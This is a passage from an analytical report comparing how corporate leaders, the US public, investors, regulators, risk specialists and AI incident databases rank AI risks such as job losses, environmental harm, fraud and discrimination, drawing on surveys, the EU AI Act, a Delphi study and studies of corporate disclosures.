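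That gap has since narrowed. Just Capital's *Mid-Year 2026 American Public, Investor, and Corporate Leader Perspectives on Responsible AI* (2026) shows that in April, 22% of leaders expected large-scale job losses, while the public stayed at 30%. An earlier question produced a wider split. Newsio's *AI’s potential excites executives and investors, but general public remains skeptical* (2025), which reproduces a CNBC report on the autumn results, shows that nearly half of the public and 20% of leaders expected AI to eliminate jobs. The two questions had different answer options, so the figures do not form a trend.

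The gap between what the public wants and what companies do is wider on support for workers. In April, 64% of the public and 57% of investors called it critical to give staff advance notice of job changes caused by AI, but only 27% of leaders said their organisation was doing so. Thirteen per cent of leaders said their firm was contributing to an industry fund for displaced workers, and 23% reported none of the listed kinds of support. The exception was training, which 68% of leaders said their firm provided and 57% of the public called critical. Unlike advance notice of a layoff, training also makes the remaining staff more useful to the employer.

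Just Capital suggests that most companies have not yet cut enough jobs to need such programmes. Only 19% of leaders had seen significant job cuts at their own organisation. That could explain the lack of severance schemes and careers advice, but it is a less convincing reason for having no plan, because many of the same leaders expect fewer entry-level jobs within three years.

The share of leaders expecting AI to do more environmental harm than good rose from 34% in autumn 2025 to 55% in January, then fell to 47% in April. Among the public, it stayed between 33% and 35%. Investors were the most pessimistic group in two of the three rounds, at 56% and 57%. Executives therefore seem at least as aware of the problem as everyone else.

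In autumn 2025, only 17% of leaders said their firm considered environmental effects in its AI strategy, and 42% said the strategy left them out entirely. Those answers predate the jump in concern, so some firms may have changed their plans since.

In April, 76% of the public, 77% of investors and 73% of leaders supported making data centre operators compensate local communities for higher energy costs and environmental damage. Most executives can easily support this because their companies rent computing power and do not run the data centres, although operators might pass some of the cost on. Fewer leaders supported a measure that could cost a wider range of firms money. In January, 78% of the public but only 53% of leaders agreed that companies should pay local taxes without special breaks.

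### How much of the AI budget should go to safety

Just Capital also asked what share of a company's total AI investment, excluding infrastructure, should go to AI safety. In April, 59% of the public and 56% of investors said more than 5%. Among corporate leaders, 54% said up to 5%, so at most 46% wanted a larger share.

A parallel question was about support for workers displaced by AI, such as retraining and severance pay. The table compares the percentages who wanted more than 5% of AI investment to go to each purpose.

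| Purpose | Public | Investors | Corporate leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 59 | 56 | 46 at most |
| Displaced workers | 58 | 43 | 17 |

The public wanted about the same for both purposes, while leaders were much less willing to pay for displaced workers. Leaders' support for the larger sum has roughly doubled from 8% or 9% since autumn 2025, but the gap with the public is still 41 points.

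Positions on safety spending have changed little. In the autumn, most leaders chose a figure between 1% and 5%. In January, 66% favoured up to 5%, and the fall to 54% by April could be due to chance. The July announcement says only that expectations on safety spending "diverge".

Most investors agreed with the public in April, even though a company's safety spending comes out of their returns. That makes their answer harder to dismiss than the public's, since the public would not be paying for it. Investors may worry more than managers do about a rare disaster that would wipe out a shareholding, and they do not have to find the money in this year's budget.

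Neither group can easily tell what companies spend now. When Just Capital (2025) released its first results, the leading developers and users of AI had not disclosed their safety spending. For a company that invests $40 million in AI, excluding infrastructure, the 5% threshold is $2 million. The McKinsey survey groups spending into dollar bands, so it cannot show which firms already pass that threshold, and respondents may disagree about whether ordinary cybersecurity counts.

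### Users, workers and customers

In a one-day online survey of 1,000 adults that Just Capital ran in August 2026, daily AI users were more likely than respondents overall to support pausing or slowing AI development so that each new model could be evaluated more carefully. *People Worry AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) reports that 78% of daily users supported this, compared with 72% of all respondents, and that 49% of daily users strongly supported a pause, compared with 36% overall. Less frequent users were less likely to support a pause and more likely to be unsure, but no more likely to be opposed.

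Seventy-two per cent of daily users said a pause would increase their trust in AI models, compared with 55% of the whole sample, and they were also more likely to want an industry coalition to monitor safety (29% against 18%). They may have seen enough errors to want better testing. But they were not turning against the technology, and were also more likely than the public as a whole to call every listed drawback of a pause a major problem, including an economic downturn (40% against 26%). Daily users may simply hold stronger opinions on all sides, or be more willing to agree with survey statements.

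Among supporters of a pause, 21% most wanted companies to address data privacy and security during it, 20% AI safety and loss of control, and 16% accuracy. Job losses and overreliance on AI drew 10% each. The published results do not break these answers down by how often people use AI, so they do not show whether users and non-users rank the risks differently.

Just Capital's National AI Monitor asks about 1,000 adults each month how AI is affecting them in several roles. In August, people reported the most positive effects at work. Customers' experience was mixed, and the environment was the only area where bad effects outweighed good ones. The September edition, which appears with Just Capital's *Americans’ Views on Business 2026* (2026), showed no significant change. People who disliked AI mentioned data centres' use of water and electricity, distrust of AI and its makers, and lost jobs.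 These scores measure experience so far, so a worker who finds AI useful now can still expect it to replace her later.

However, executives view AI at work more favourably than workers do. In April, 84% of corporate leaders said AI had improved their job satisfaction, compared with 43% of employed Americans who use it. International Business Times' *Executives Are Twice As Likely As Workers To Trust AI* (2026) reports a survey by Charter, a company that researches work, which found that executives are twice as likely as workers to trust AI over their own judgement. Executives mostly choose which tools they use and for what, while a junior employee may have to correct a tool's mistakes or lose to it the tasks that would have trained her. In another August poll by Just Capital, 47% of Americans aged 18 to 25 worried that AI would make it harder to get an entry-level job in their field.

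Executives' greater trust could lead them to underestimate errors that their staff quietly fix. Any such underestimation must be limited, since inaccuracy is the risk that firms most often call relevant.

### EY's comparison with consumers

A 2025 comparison by EY suggests a much larger difference in worry. It used separate surveys of senior executives and consumers, and found that the executives were on average half as worried about AI risks as the consumers. EY has a commercial interest in this result, as it does in its figures on losses.

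This average measures how worried each group is, not how it ranks the risks. If executives were exactly half as worried as consumers about every item, both groups would still rank the items in the same order. The result also differs from Just Capital's from the same year, when 46% of leaders and 53% of the public were highly concerned about safety. One likely reason is that executives and consumers have different companies in mind. When asked whether firms use AI responsibly, an executive will probably think of her own firm, whose safeguards she knows and may have approved, while a consumer will think of companies in general or the ones in the news.

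Executives are more cautious than the public in some respects. In January, 78% of the leaders in Just Capital's survey wanted AI to face more regulatory oversight than social media has had, compared with 59% of the public.

### How much of the gap comes from the questions

National polls usually show a much more alarmed public. A poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation, found that 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast and eight in ten want it kept under human control (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). Concern about jobs crossed party lines. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, nearly three in four said technology firms were not doing enough to prevent harm (International Business Times, *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI*, 2026). *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that 84% of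 registered voters see AI as a threat to American workers.

That last figure is far higher than the 16% of firms that called workforce displacement a relevant risk in McKinsey's survey. The two aren't directly comparable, though, because voters were judging a threat to the country's workers and managers were judging what mattered to their organisation.

Comparing executives with the public is fairer when the executives are asked about society. Of the leaders Just Capital surveyed, 72% expected AI to have a negative effect on unemployment, a larger share than among the public. Only 14% of firms called environmental harm relevant to them, but 43% of Just Capital's respondents in leadership were highly concerned about it, again slightly more than the public. Firms put inaccuracy first among relevant risks, while the leaders ranked misinformation and malicious use above inaccurate outputs as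 the worst threats. The two surveys reached different people, but sampling alone is unlikely to explain differences this large.

Investors' answers depend on the question too. Investment Week's *Two thirds of investors flag AI boom as biggest ESG risk* (2026) reports a study by the fund manager Capital Group in which two thirds of institutional investors and intermediaries named the AI boom's environmental effects as the most significant environmental, social and governance (ESG) risk in the near future. Asking about ESG risks already pointed them towards the environment. In April, Just Capital's investors, who could compare the environment with safety and social stability, ranked it well behind both.

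The public's answers depend just as much on how the question is asked. People are likely to say yes if asked only whether AI threatens workers. When supporters of a pause had to choose a single concern for companies to address during it, only 10% chose job losses. Their three most common answers were privacy and security, safety, and accuracy, all of which could appear on a corporate risk register. The figure for job losses was probably lower because a pause to evaluate models would do little for employment. However, jobs and the environment also ranked below safety and privacy in the March survey, which did not concern a pause.

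Most of the apparent disagreement about jobs and the environment disappears when executives and the public answer the same question. The evidence for a difference over loss of control is stronger, because both groups ranked the same five risks in autumn 2025 and placed it far apart. However, that was a single survey round, and Just Capital then changed the list. Firms may also be moving towards the public's view as they adopt AI agents, since 44% of firms already consider autonomous or unintended actions relevant.

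The groups still disagree about spending when everyone answers the same question about what companies in general should spend. The 41-point gap on displaced workers is far too large to be explained by chance. The gap on safety spending is at least 13 points, which is large enough to take seriously but much less certain with only about 100 executives. Most executives already expect AI to worsen unemployment, so ignorance doesn't seem to be what keeps them from spending more on displaced workers. More surveys and complaints about people's fears for their jobs would add little to what executives know. A rule or a bargain that made employers pay part of the cost of displacement would give them a reason to budget for it.

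## What regulators and risk specialists rank highest, and what companies disclose

Regulators seldom publish a ranking of AI risks, so outsiders have to infer one from what lawmakers ban, where they impose extra duties and whom agencies pursue. The inference is rough because an agency can act only within its legal powers. A securities regulator may never mention job losses, for example, even if its staff consider them serious.

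### What regulators ban, delay and pursue

The EU's AI Act comes closest to an official ranking, because it sorts uses of AI into tiers. Article 5 prohibits some uses, including social scoring, manipulative systems that cause significant harm, the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases, and software that infers people's emotions at work or school, except for medical or safety reasons. The next tier covers "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants, scoring borrowers, marking students' work and weighing evidence in criminal cases. Companies can sell these systems if the systems meet certain requirements. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a classification meant for auditors, summarises these as data governance, technical documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

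In most of these uses, an organisation assesses or influences people who have little power to refuse. Firms in McKinsey's survey, by contrast, put inaccuracy and cybersecurity first and fairness ninth. The Act's high-risk list includes software that helps choose which workers to dismiss, but not a decision to replace a whole department with software.

In 2026 EU lawmakers used the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, to postpone the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 or later, as Saeri and colleagues note in their study of corporate disclosures. They also added a ban on AI "nudification" apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission. The dates alone suggest that lawmakers now consider fake sexual images more urgent than biased hiring software, though the delay also had a practical cause. The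 technical standards that companies need to show compliance were late, and a ban on one kind of app can work without them.

California's legislators concentrated on much rarer events. Their Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 covers developers of the most powerful models. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. For example, a model might help someone make a biological weapon, or might itself carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Large developers must publish how they assess such risks and report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. A hiring tool that unfairly rejected thousands of applicants would fall outside California's definition, although the EU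 classes such tools as high-risk.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which protects investors, has paid most attention to what companies say about AI. Its former chair Gary Gensler repeatedly warned against "AI-washing", or exaggerated and misleading claims about AI. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the agency's 2024 review of disclosures asked companies to define their use of AI, describe risks specific to their business and substantiate their claims. In 2025 the SEC charged Presto Automation, a restaurant technology company, over misleading statements about its AI product. These priorities date from Gensler's time, and later chairs may have others.

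The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, has also pursued deceptive claims about AI but has taken a particular interest in risks to children. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they measure and limit the harm that companion chatbots may do to children and teenagers. Such an order does not accuse a company of breaking the law.

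So a deployer cannot take a single ranking of risks from its regulators. For example, an insurer would face demands about fairness if it used AI to price policies in Europe, and about deception if it used AI to answer customers' questions in the United States. None of these measures deals mainly with job losses or environmental damage.

### Which risks US federal documents mention

A broader but cruder measure is how often official documents mention each risk. In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) analysed 684 US federal documents on AI from January 2020 to January 2026, including laws, executive orders, agency guidance and bills. They used a language model to judge how fully each document covered each of 24 risks, from a list that MIT researchers had compiled from earlier classifications. Saeri and colleagues used the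 same list for both their Delphi study and their study of companies, so the results are easier to compare than most in this field.

Weaknesses that let attackers compromise an AI system came up most often, in 49% of the documents. Unreliable performance appeared in 38% and competitive races between developers or states in 37%. Privacy appeared in 27%, discrimination in 13%, environmental harm in 6%, inequality and unemployment in 5%, and the concentration of power in 3%. "Governance failure" would rank second at 39%, but that figure is doubtful. In notes on an earlier version of the same work, the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Governance Map* warns that the language model did not interpret the category well enough for the result to be reliable.

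Most mentions are brief. Hung and colleagues counted coverage as good only if a document described specific measures, typically in a paragraph or more. By that standard, 73 documents gave good coverage to security weaknesses, 37 to discrimination, 7 to inequality and unemployment, and 2 to environmental harm.

These counts measure attention rather than enforcement, since a bill that never passed counts as much as a binding rule. The archive also leaves out most general laws that apply to AI without mentioning it, which matters most for heavily regulated industries. Experts in the Delphi study rated finance extremely vulnerable to 17 of the 24 risks, yet fewer than 30% of the federal documents on each broad group of risks mentioned finance. Existing banking and insurance law may fill part of that gap.

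Only nine documents mentioned the risks that arise when several AI systems interact. The older financial rules are less likely to fill this gap for AI agents, because none was written with those risks in mind. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* argues that the major AI regulations also predate the use of agents. Firms may be ahead of lawmakers here, since many in McKinsey's survey already considered autonomous or unintended actions a relevant risk.

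### What the specialists judged most severe

The Delphi study offers an explicit ranking from people who work on AI risk. Each needed at least two years of relevant experience or three substantial research contributions. Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all of them. The experts could revise their ratings after each round.

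For each risk in their own fields, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was between 2025 and 2030. They did this twice, first assuming that companies and governments would add no new AI-specific safeguards, then assuming that they would make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity if nobody adds safeguards.

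| Risk | What it covers | Average severity (1 to 5) | Estimated chance of catastrophic harm, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | AI systems that can cause mass harm, whether through misuse, malfunction or goals of their own | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) |
| Competitive dynamics | Developers or states that race each other and release unsafe systems | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) |
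| Weapons and cyberattacks | People who use AI to build weapons or attack computer systems | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) |
| Power centralisation | Control over AI and its benefits that ends up with a few groups | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) |
| False information | AI systems that unintentionally spread falsehoods | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) |

The order within the table means little, because only 0.05 points separate the top risk from the bottom one. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years.

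With pragmatic safeguards, the average severity of every risk fell, but the estimated chance of catastrophe stayed above 10% for five: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, environmental harm, and "inequality and unemployment". Few firms in McKinsey's survey called the environment or workforce displacement relevant, although the specialists see large remaining dangers in these areas.

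### How far to trust the estimates

In this study, "catastrophic" can mean more than a million deaths, financial losses of $100 billion or more, or the global collapse of democracy. If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, the experts had to use the highest level that any of those harms would reach, according to the instructions published by MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study. Two experts who both answered 20% could therefore have been thinking of very different events.

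The level below is just as mixed. "Severe" harm includes up to a million deaths, but also a privacy breach that affects more than a million people. The breach at UnitedHealth's subsidiary described earlier would have counted as severe if AI had caused it. A company that used this scale to set its budget would have to separate the two kinds of harm, because few people would consider stolen records as bad as mass casualties.

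The probabilities are personal judgements that nobody can check against a record of past AI catastrophes, and they become hard to believe when combined. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, the chance of at least one catastrophe in that time would be about 85%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a combined figure and caution that the outcomes are probably correlated. The categories also overlap. For example, a terrorist who used AI to design a pathogen would fit both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks".

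Specialists may generally overestimate extreme risks. In earlier research on long-range forecasting, experts in a field often gave much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than people with a record of accurate predictions did. Saeri and colleagues say their results agree with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude. That is a loose test, because an estimate of 20% would pass even if the platforms' forecast were 2%.

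The people who took part may also be unusually worried. The researchers recruited through invitations, referrals and a public form where experts could nominate themselves. Of the 826 people whose invitations they could track, 163 completed the survey. The number who rated each risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. Universities employed 45% of those who gave an employer, while only 12 people worked for governments and nine for leading AI companies. About four in five came from Europe or North America.

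Even this group disagreed on priorities. When all the experts could pick up to three top concerns from the full list, only 27% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice. Power centralisation was second, at 24%.

The study is therefore better evidence that specialists worry about large-scale harms than of each risk's exact odds or rank. A deployer would also need to know how much each safeguard costs and how well it works, which the researchers did not ask about.

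### Who is exposed and who should act

The panel agreed more about who is exposed to AI risks. It rated users and affected people as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all of them. One expert described a bank that uses biased software to help it make loans. The expert argued that the bank is vulnerable, but that a person who is denied a loan is more vulnerable, despite never using the software.

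The panel gave the highest responsibility for dealing with risks to developers of general-purpose models, which other companies adapt for many tasks, and to "governance actors", meaning governments, regulators and standards bodies. Several experts reasoned that developers choose a model's design and training data, so a safeguard at that stage can protect everyone downstream. The panel gave deployers moderate to high responsibility for many risks, and affected people minimal to moderate responsibility for most.

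Some experts objected that users have more control than this suggests. One said that people often provoke chatbots into producing toxic content. Another compared developers to knife makers, who would have to sell blunt knives if the law held them responsible for every stabbing. Saeri and colleagues consider such disagreements largely about values, so more data would not settle them. Disagreement about who is vulnerable is more factual, and better records of harm could reduce it.

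Even if developers and regulators take the lead, deployers still have work that nobody else can do. For example, the maker of a general-purpose model cannot know that a particular insurer will discipline staff who depart from the software's estimate. Also, few of the specialists on the panel worked for the regulators or leading developers they assigned most of the job to.

### What the largest companies acknowledge

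Saeri and colleagues then examined whether large companies publicly acknowledge the same 24 risks. Their sample contained the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value in December 2025, plus 100 drawn at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000. To estimate results for the whole top 1,000, they gave each company in the random group nine times the weight of one in the top 100. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for this study and the Delphi study. It reviewed the designs but, according to the researchers, did not influence the results.

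The researchers collected 539 documents, including an annual report from every company, sustainability reports and AI policies. A language model searched passages about AI for acknowledgements, which are statements that a risk exists or matters, whether or not the company describes a response. A human reviewer checked the result for every company and risk. On a sample of 500 passages, the model agreed with the human coders at least as well as they agreed with one another. The coders sometimes agreed only modestly, so identifying an acknowledgement is partly a matter of judgement. The researchers also managed to email 173 of the companies to ask for corrections, but only 16 responded.

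Thirty-two of the top 100 companies acknowledged none of the risks, as did an estimated 62% of the top 1,000 (95% interval: 54% to 70%). The next table compares the top 100 with the other two groups for half of the risks.

| Risk | Among specialists' five most severe | US federal documents that mention it (%) | Top 100 companies that acknowledge it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | No | 13 | 41 |
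| Weapons and cyberattacks | Yes | 16 | 35 |
| Fraud and scams | No | 23 | 29 |
| Loss of privacy | No | 27 | 26 |
| Unreliable performance | No | 38 | 18 |
| False information | Yes | 13 | 16 |
| Environmental harm | No | 6 | 16 |
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | No | 49 | 15 |
| Dangerous capabilities | Yes | 18 | 4 |
| Inequality and unemployment | No | 5 | 3 |
| Competitive dynamics | Yes | 37 | 0 |
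| Power centralisation | Yes | 3 | 0 |

The federal figures for fraud and weapons may be swapped, because Hung and colleagues number these two risks in the opposite order from the other studies.

Across the whole list, Saeri and colleagues found no correlation between how severe the experts considered a risk and how many of the top 100 acknowledged it. The coefficient was −0.16, on a scale from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (identical orders). Because there were so few risks to compare, the 95% interval is wide, from −0.54 to 0.28. It excludes a close match between the two orders but includes both a weak positive relationship and a fairly strong negative one.

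The experts were judging harm to the whole world, while an annual report describes dangers to the company, so a close match would have been surprising. A supermarket chain, for example, has little reason to tell its shareholders about a race between AI developers. A fairer comparison takes account of each company's industry. Among the top 100 companies, the chance that a company acknowledged a risk rose by 7.4 percentage points for each extra point of vulnerability, on a five-point scale, that experts gave its industry. But even companies in industries with the highest rating left out the risk 77% of the time.

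Companies were no more likely to acknowledge the risks experts held them most responsible for than other risks. Eleven of the 13 general-purpose developers in the top 100 acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only two acknowledged misalignment, in which an AI system acts against the goals of its designers or users. OpenAI and Anthropic are not among the 13 because the sample includes only publicly traded companies.

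### Annual filings and AI policies

Listed companies in the United States must describe their most significant risks in a yearly filing to the SEC and can face lawsuits or penalties if they mislead investors. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues searched more than 30,000 of these filings for mentions of AI. The share of companies that mentioned AI in the risk section rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024.

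Many of those companies apparently do not consider AI central to their business. Twenty-six per cent of all companies mentioned AI among their risks but not in their business description. The growth may reflect real exposure, but it could also have come from SEC pressure and the example of other companies' filings.

The researchers read the 2024 filings of 50 companies, including ten of the largest technology companies, to find out which risks they meant. The average filing had 11 sentences about legal risks from AI, eight about competition, five about risks to society and two about reputation. Companies worried, for instance, about the cost of complying with new laws or about falling behind rivals. The list of 24 risks has no category for either worry, which helps explain how a company can write about AI risk at length without acknowledging any of the 24.

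The social risks that did appear were mostly ones that could hurt the company, such as hackers using AI. None of the 50 filings mentioned that AI could harm the environment or displace workers. The largest technology companies often attributed social risks to other people's misuse of their products and rarely acknowledged their own part. Much of the language was generic. Cognizant, an IT services company, was more specific than most and warned that testing AI for security, accuracy and bias could reduce its profit margins.

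Disclosure rules partly explain why the companies did not mention jobs or the environment in their filings. A filing has to cover what is material to investors, and job cuts that save money may not qualify. A sample of 50 companies could also easily miss a risk that only a few percent of companies mention.

Just Capital's *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety* looks at policies rather than risks. In August 2026 the organisation checked what 1,002 of the largest US companies disclose on nine subjects, chosen to reflect the American public's priorities. Nearly half, 498, disclosed nothing on these subjects, and only the software company Salesforce covered all nine. The most common disclosure, made by 26% of companies, was that the board oversees AI, and 119 companies disclosed only that.

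Fewer companies had published commitments on the issues Americans put first in Just Capital's March survey. Twenty-three per cent had a policy or principles that mention protecting personal data, 14% mentioned keeping humans in charge, and 10% mentioned preventing harm, deception or manipulation. Stating that the board oversees AI is easier, because it doesn't commit the company to any particular limit on how it uses the technology.

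### Whether silence means neglect

Companies can reasonably reply that they manage many risks without writing about them. Publicly describing weaknesses might help attackers, and admitting that a product makes mistakes could be used against a company in a lawsuit. Saeri and colleagues found that 71 of the top 100 companies reported taking some action against AI risks, but only 68 acknowledged a risk, so at least three described safeguards without saying what they were for. Most of the others did not link their safeguards to particular risks either.

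McKinsey's survey allows a rough test of this reply, because respondents could admit to a risk without their company being named. The results support the reply well for inaccuracy, which 71% of firms said they were mitigating. Among the top 100 companies, 18% publicly acknowledged unreliable performance and 16% false information, so at most 34% acknowledged either. The samples differ, but the largest companies generally disclose more than smaller ones, so the gap is harder to explain by company size. Many firms are probably working on errors they do not discuss publicly.

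The reply is much weaker for job losses. Only 3% of the top 100 publicly acknowledged inequality and unemployment, and only 11% of firms in the survey said they were mitigating workforce displacement, even though managers had less reason to be discreet there.

Companies may have the opposite problem with discrimination, talking about it more readily than they act on it. The top 100 acknowledge it more than any other risk, yet only 22% of firms in McKinsey's survey said they were mitigating risks to equity and fairness. Fairness appears in most published sets of AI principles, so a company can mention it by adopting standard wording.

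Outsiders cannot tell from such documents which companies manage their risks well. Saeri and colleagues propose that every large company report on a short common list of AI risks, plus the risks its industry is most vulnerable to and those its role makes it responsible for. Each company would also state which safeguard addresses which risk. They cite climate reporting as a precedent. After the United Kingdom required listed companies to publish their greenhouse gas emissions, those companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to similar companies elsewhere in Europe.

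That precedent may make the proposal look more promising than it is, because outsiders can compare emissions from year to year but can't compare paragraphs about discrimination in the same way. Cybersecurity may be a closer parallel. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that companies wrote more about cyber risks after the SEC issued guidance, but that researchers still disagree about whether the disclosures became more informative.

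## What incident records show about who is harmed

There is no complete record of the people AI has harmed, though one would help settle which group ranks the risks best. The main public collections rely on news reports, so they are better evidence that a kind of harm happens than of how common it is.

### How two databases collect cases

The AI Incident Database is a public archive of harms and near harms from AI systems. Anyone can submit a case, and human editors decide whether AI played a large enough part for the case to qualify. Stanford HAI counts 362 incidents for 2025, up 55% from 233 for 2024. The yearly figure stayed below 100 until 2022.

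*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 entries that editors added to the AI Incident Database between May and July 2026, up from 109 in the previous three months and 108 in the three before those. The database's *Large language model developers* page now includes incident number 1,783, so editors have added at least 165 more since July. Editors also add old cases they had missed, such as a 2021 wrongful arrest added in the summer, so these figures don't measure how much harm occurred in 2026.

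The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a largely automated monitor, described in its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents (harm occurred), hazards (harm could plausibly occur) and unrelated news. They also classify each article separately, and if the event's label differs from the most common article label, the article label replaces it.

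Stanford HAI reports that the monthly count of incidents on the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* peaked at 435 in January 2026, with a six-month average of 326. The monitor's combined total of incidents and hazards rose from about 17,629 in mid-September to about 19,660 in early December, or roughly 750 a month. This does not mean harm has doubled since January, because the total includes hazards and may also include older cases, which the OECD is still reclassifying.

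Many hazards are only warnings. At least 11 of the first 18 entries on the list on 5 December were hazards, and one of them was an investor's warning that unregulated AI could lead to human extinction. Two others appear to describe the same fall in the price of Bitcoin.

Researchers who want to count actual harms have to clean the data first. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined three incident databases, including AIAAIC, and removed duplicates and events without harm. This left 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026.

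### Which harms appear in the record

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to sort the AI Incident Database's entries by type of risk. In one published breakdown, malicious use accounted for 35% of all incidents and 57% of those from 2025. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up 329 of the 426 malicious cases, or about 27% of all incidents. Failures and limitations of AI systems were the second-largest category, with 22% of all incidents. The tracker has since grown to 1,600 incidents, and the same two categories still lead.

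The table sets this record beside the rankings from the earlier surveys.

| Source | What it measures | At the top | Jobs and the environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms (McKinsey survey) | Relevance to the organisation | Inaccuracy; cybersecurity | Relevant to 16% and 14% of firms |
| US public (Just Capital, March 2026) | Importance among AI issues | Preventing harm, deception and manipulation; keeping humans in charge | Below safety and privacy |
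| Specialists (Delphi study) | Severity for the world, without new safeguards | Dangerous capabilities; competitive dynamics; weapons and cyberattacks | Over 10% chance of catastrophe from each, even with safeguards |
| AI Incident Database (MIT classification) | Number of recorded incidents | Malicious use, mostly fraud; system failures | One incident with more than negligible direct environmental damage; no separate figure for jobs |

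Of the groups' concerns, the public's concern about deception most closely matches the incidents recorded most often. But most people learn about AI harms from the news, and the incident databases also draw on news reports. The match could mean that the public judges the risks well, or only that both depend on the same stories.

McKinsey's survey has no separate category for fraud among its 15 risks. This does not show that firms neglect fraud, because criminals usually run the AI systems used in scams. A bank or social network may be able to stop some scams, but most companies cannot reduce this risk by changing their own use of AI. A firm that wants to learn from incident records should set aside cases like these and look for organisations that used AI as it does.

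The risks firms ranked lowest are also more prominent in the incident record than in the survey. Only 7% of firms considered physical safety relevant, and only 4% considered political stability relevant. Yet Atherton's summer list has 18 entries about vehicles, robots and other physical systems, and 25 about political influence. Most of the physical cases involve a few kinds of product, such as robotaxis and delivery robots, that most companies do not use.

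The figure for political influence is less reliable. Fourteen of its 25 entries concern Kosovo, where fake election videos prompted Atherton to search local news for earlier cases. Without those 14 entries, political influence would drop from second place among the ten groups to joint sixth. Atherton warns readers not to treat the groups as measures of how often each harm happens.

### Who suffers the harm and who runs the system

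AI incidents often harm people who are not using the system. Allmendinger and colleagues cite earlier research that found many incidents hurt third parties, groups or society as a whole. Scam victims fit this pattern, as do people arrested after a false facial recognition match.

A more exact breakdown is difficult because the labels are broad. Of the 18 OECD entries mentioned above, 12 listed the "general public" as affected. That label covered both an 81-year-old man in Taiwan targeted by a romance scammer and people who owned Bitcoin when its price fell, so a company could not use it to decide whom to protect first.

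The deployers named in incident records are mostly well-known companies. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) counted incidents in the AI Incident Database by deployer and found that Tesla had the most, with 39, followed by Facebook with 36 and Google with 28. The rest of the top seven were Amazon, OpenAI, the robotaxi company Cruise and "unknown". These companies' products reach millions of people or drive on public roads, so both their exposure and the press's interest in them are unusually high. An insurer's internal software could affect many patients without appearing in such a list.

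The databases also differ on who counts as a deployer. When hackers exploited an AI system at Meta, the AI Incident Database listed both the hackers and Meta as deployers. Allmendinger and colleagues instead used the EU AI Act's definition, which leaves out private users.

Severity is harder still to classify. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research rated the same ten incidents on ten kinds of harm. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Several language models agreed with the reviewers' final verdict at least that closely, but this is a low standard. Even if every harm reached the database, ranking them by severity would take a good deal of judgement.

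The entries also differ in how much harm they represent. One entry in the summer list covers a deadly US strike on an Iranian primary school, in which an AI targeting system reportedly played a part. Another covers scammers who used a fake picture of a missing puppy to demand a vet's fee. A third covers more than 8,000 people whom Discord's automated moderation reportedly banned by mistake.

### What firms report about themselves

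In McKinsey's survey, 8% of organisations said they had experienced an AI incident in 2024, and the same share did in 2025. In 2025, another 5% did not know whether they had. Among organisations that reported incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%, while the share with one or two fell from 42% to 29%.

The sample for these follow-up questions is only about 40 organisations (8% of about 500). The rise from 30% to half of them, about 20, is barely larger than chance could plausibly produce. The share of affected organisations that rated their own response "excellent" or "good" also fell, from 67% to 42%.

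Even this small group's answers suggest that the public record is far from complete. The 40 or so organisations had roughly 130 incidents in total, counting only the lowest number in the range each selected. That is more than a third of the AI Incident Database's worldwide total for 2025, from a sample of about 500 organisations. Some of the incidents may have been too minor for the database, but Stanford HAI gives the OECD's definition for these results, which requires harm to people, property, communities or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of rights or legal obligations.

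The 8% figure is probably also too low, because managers can report only what they have noticed. A chatbot that deletes a customer's order is likely to prompt a complaint, but software that wrongly rejects a good job applicant may seem to the employer to be working normally.

Firms rarely report incidents to their investors. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents to companies that had filed reports with the SEC before and after the event. The companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. In half of the cases, the company did not mention even the general type of risk, either beforehand or in its next regular filing.

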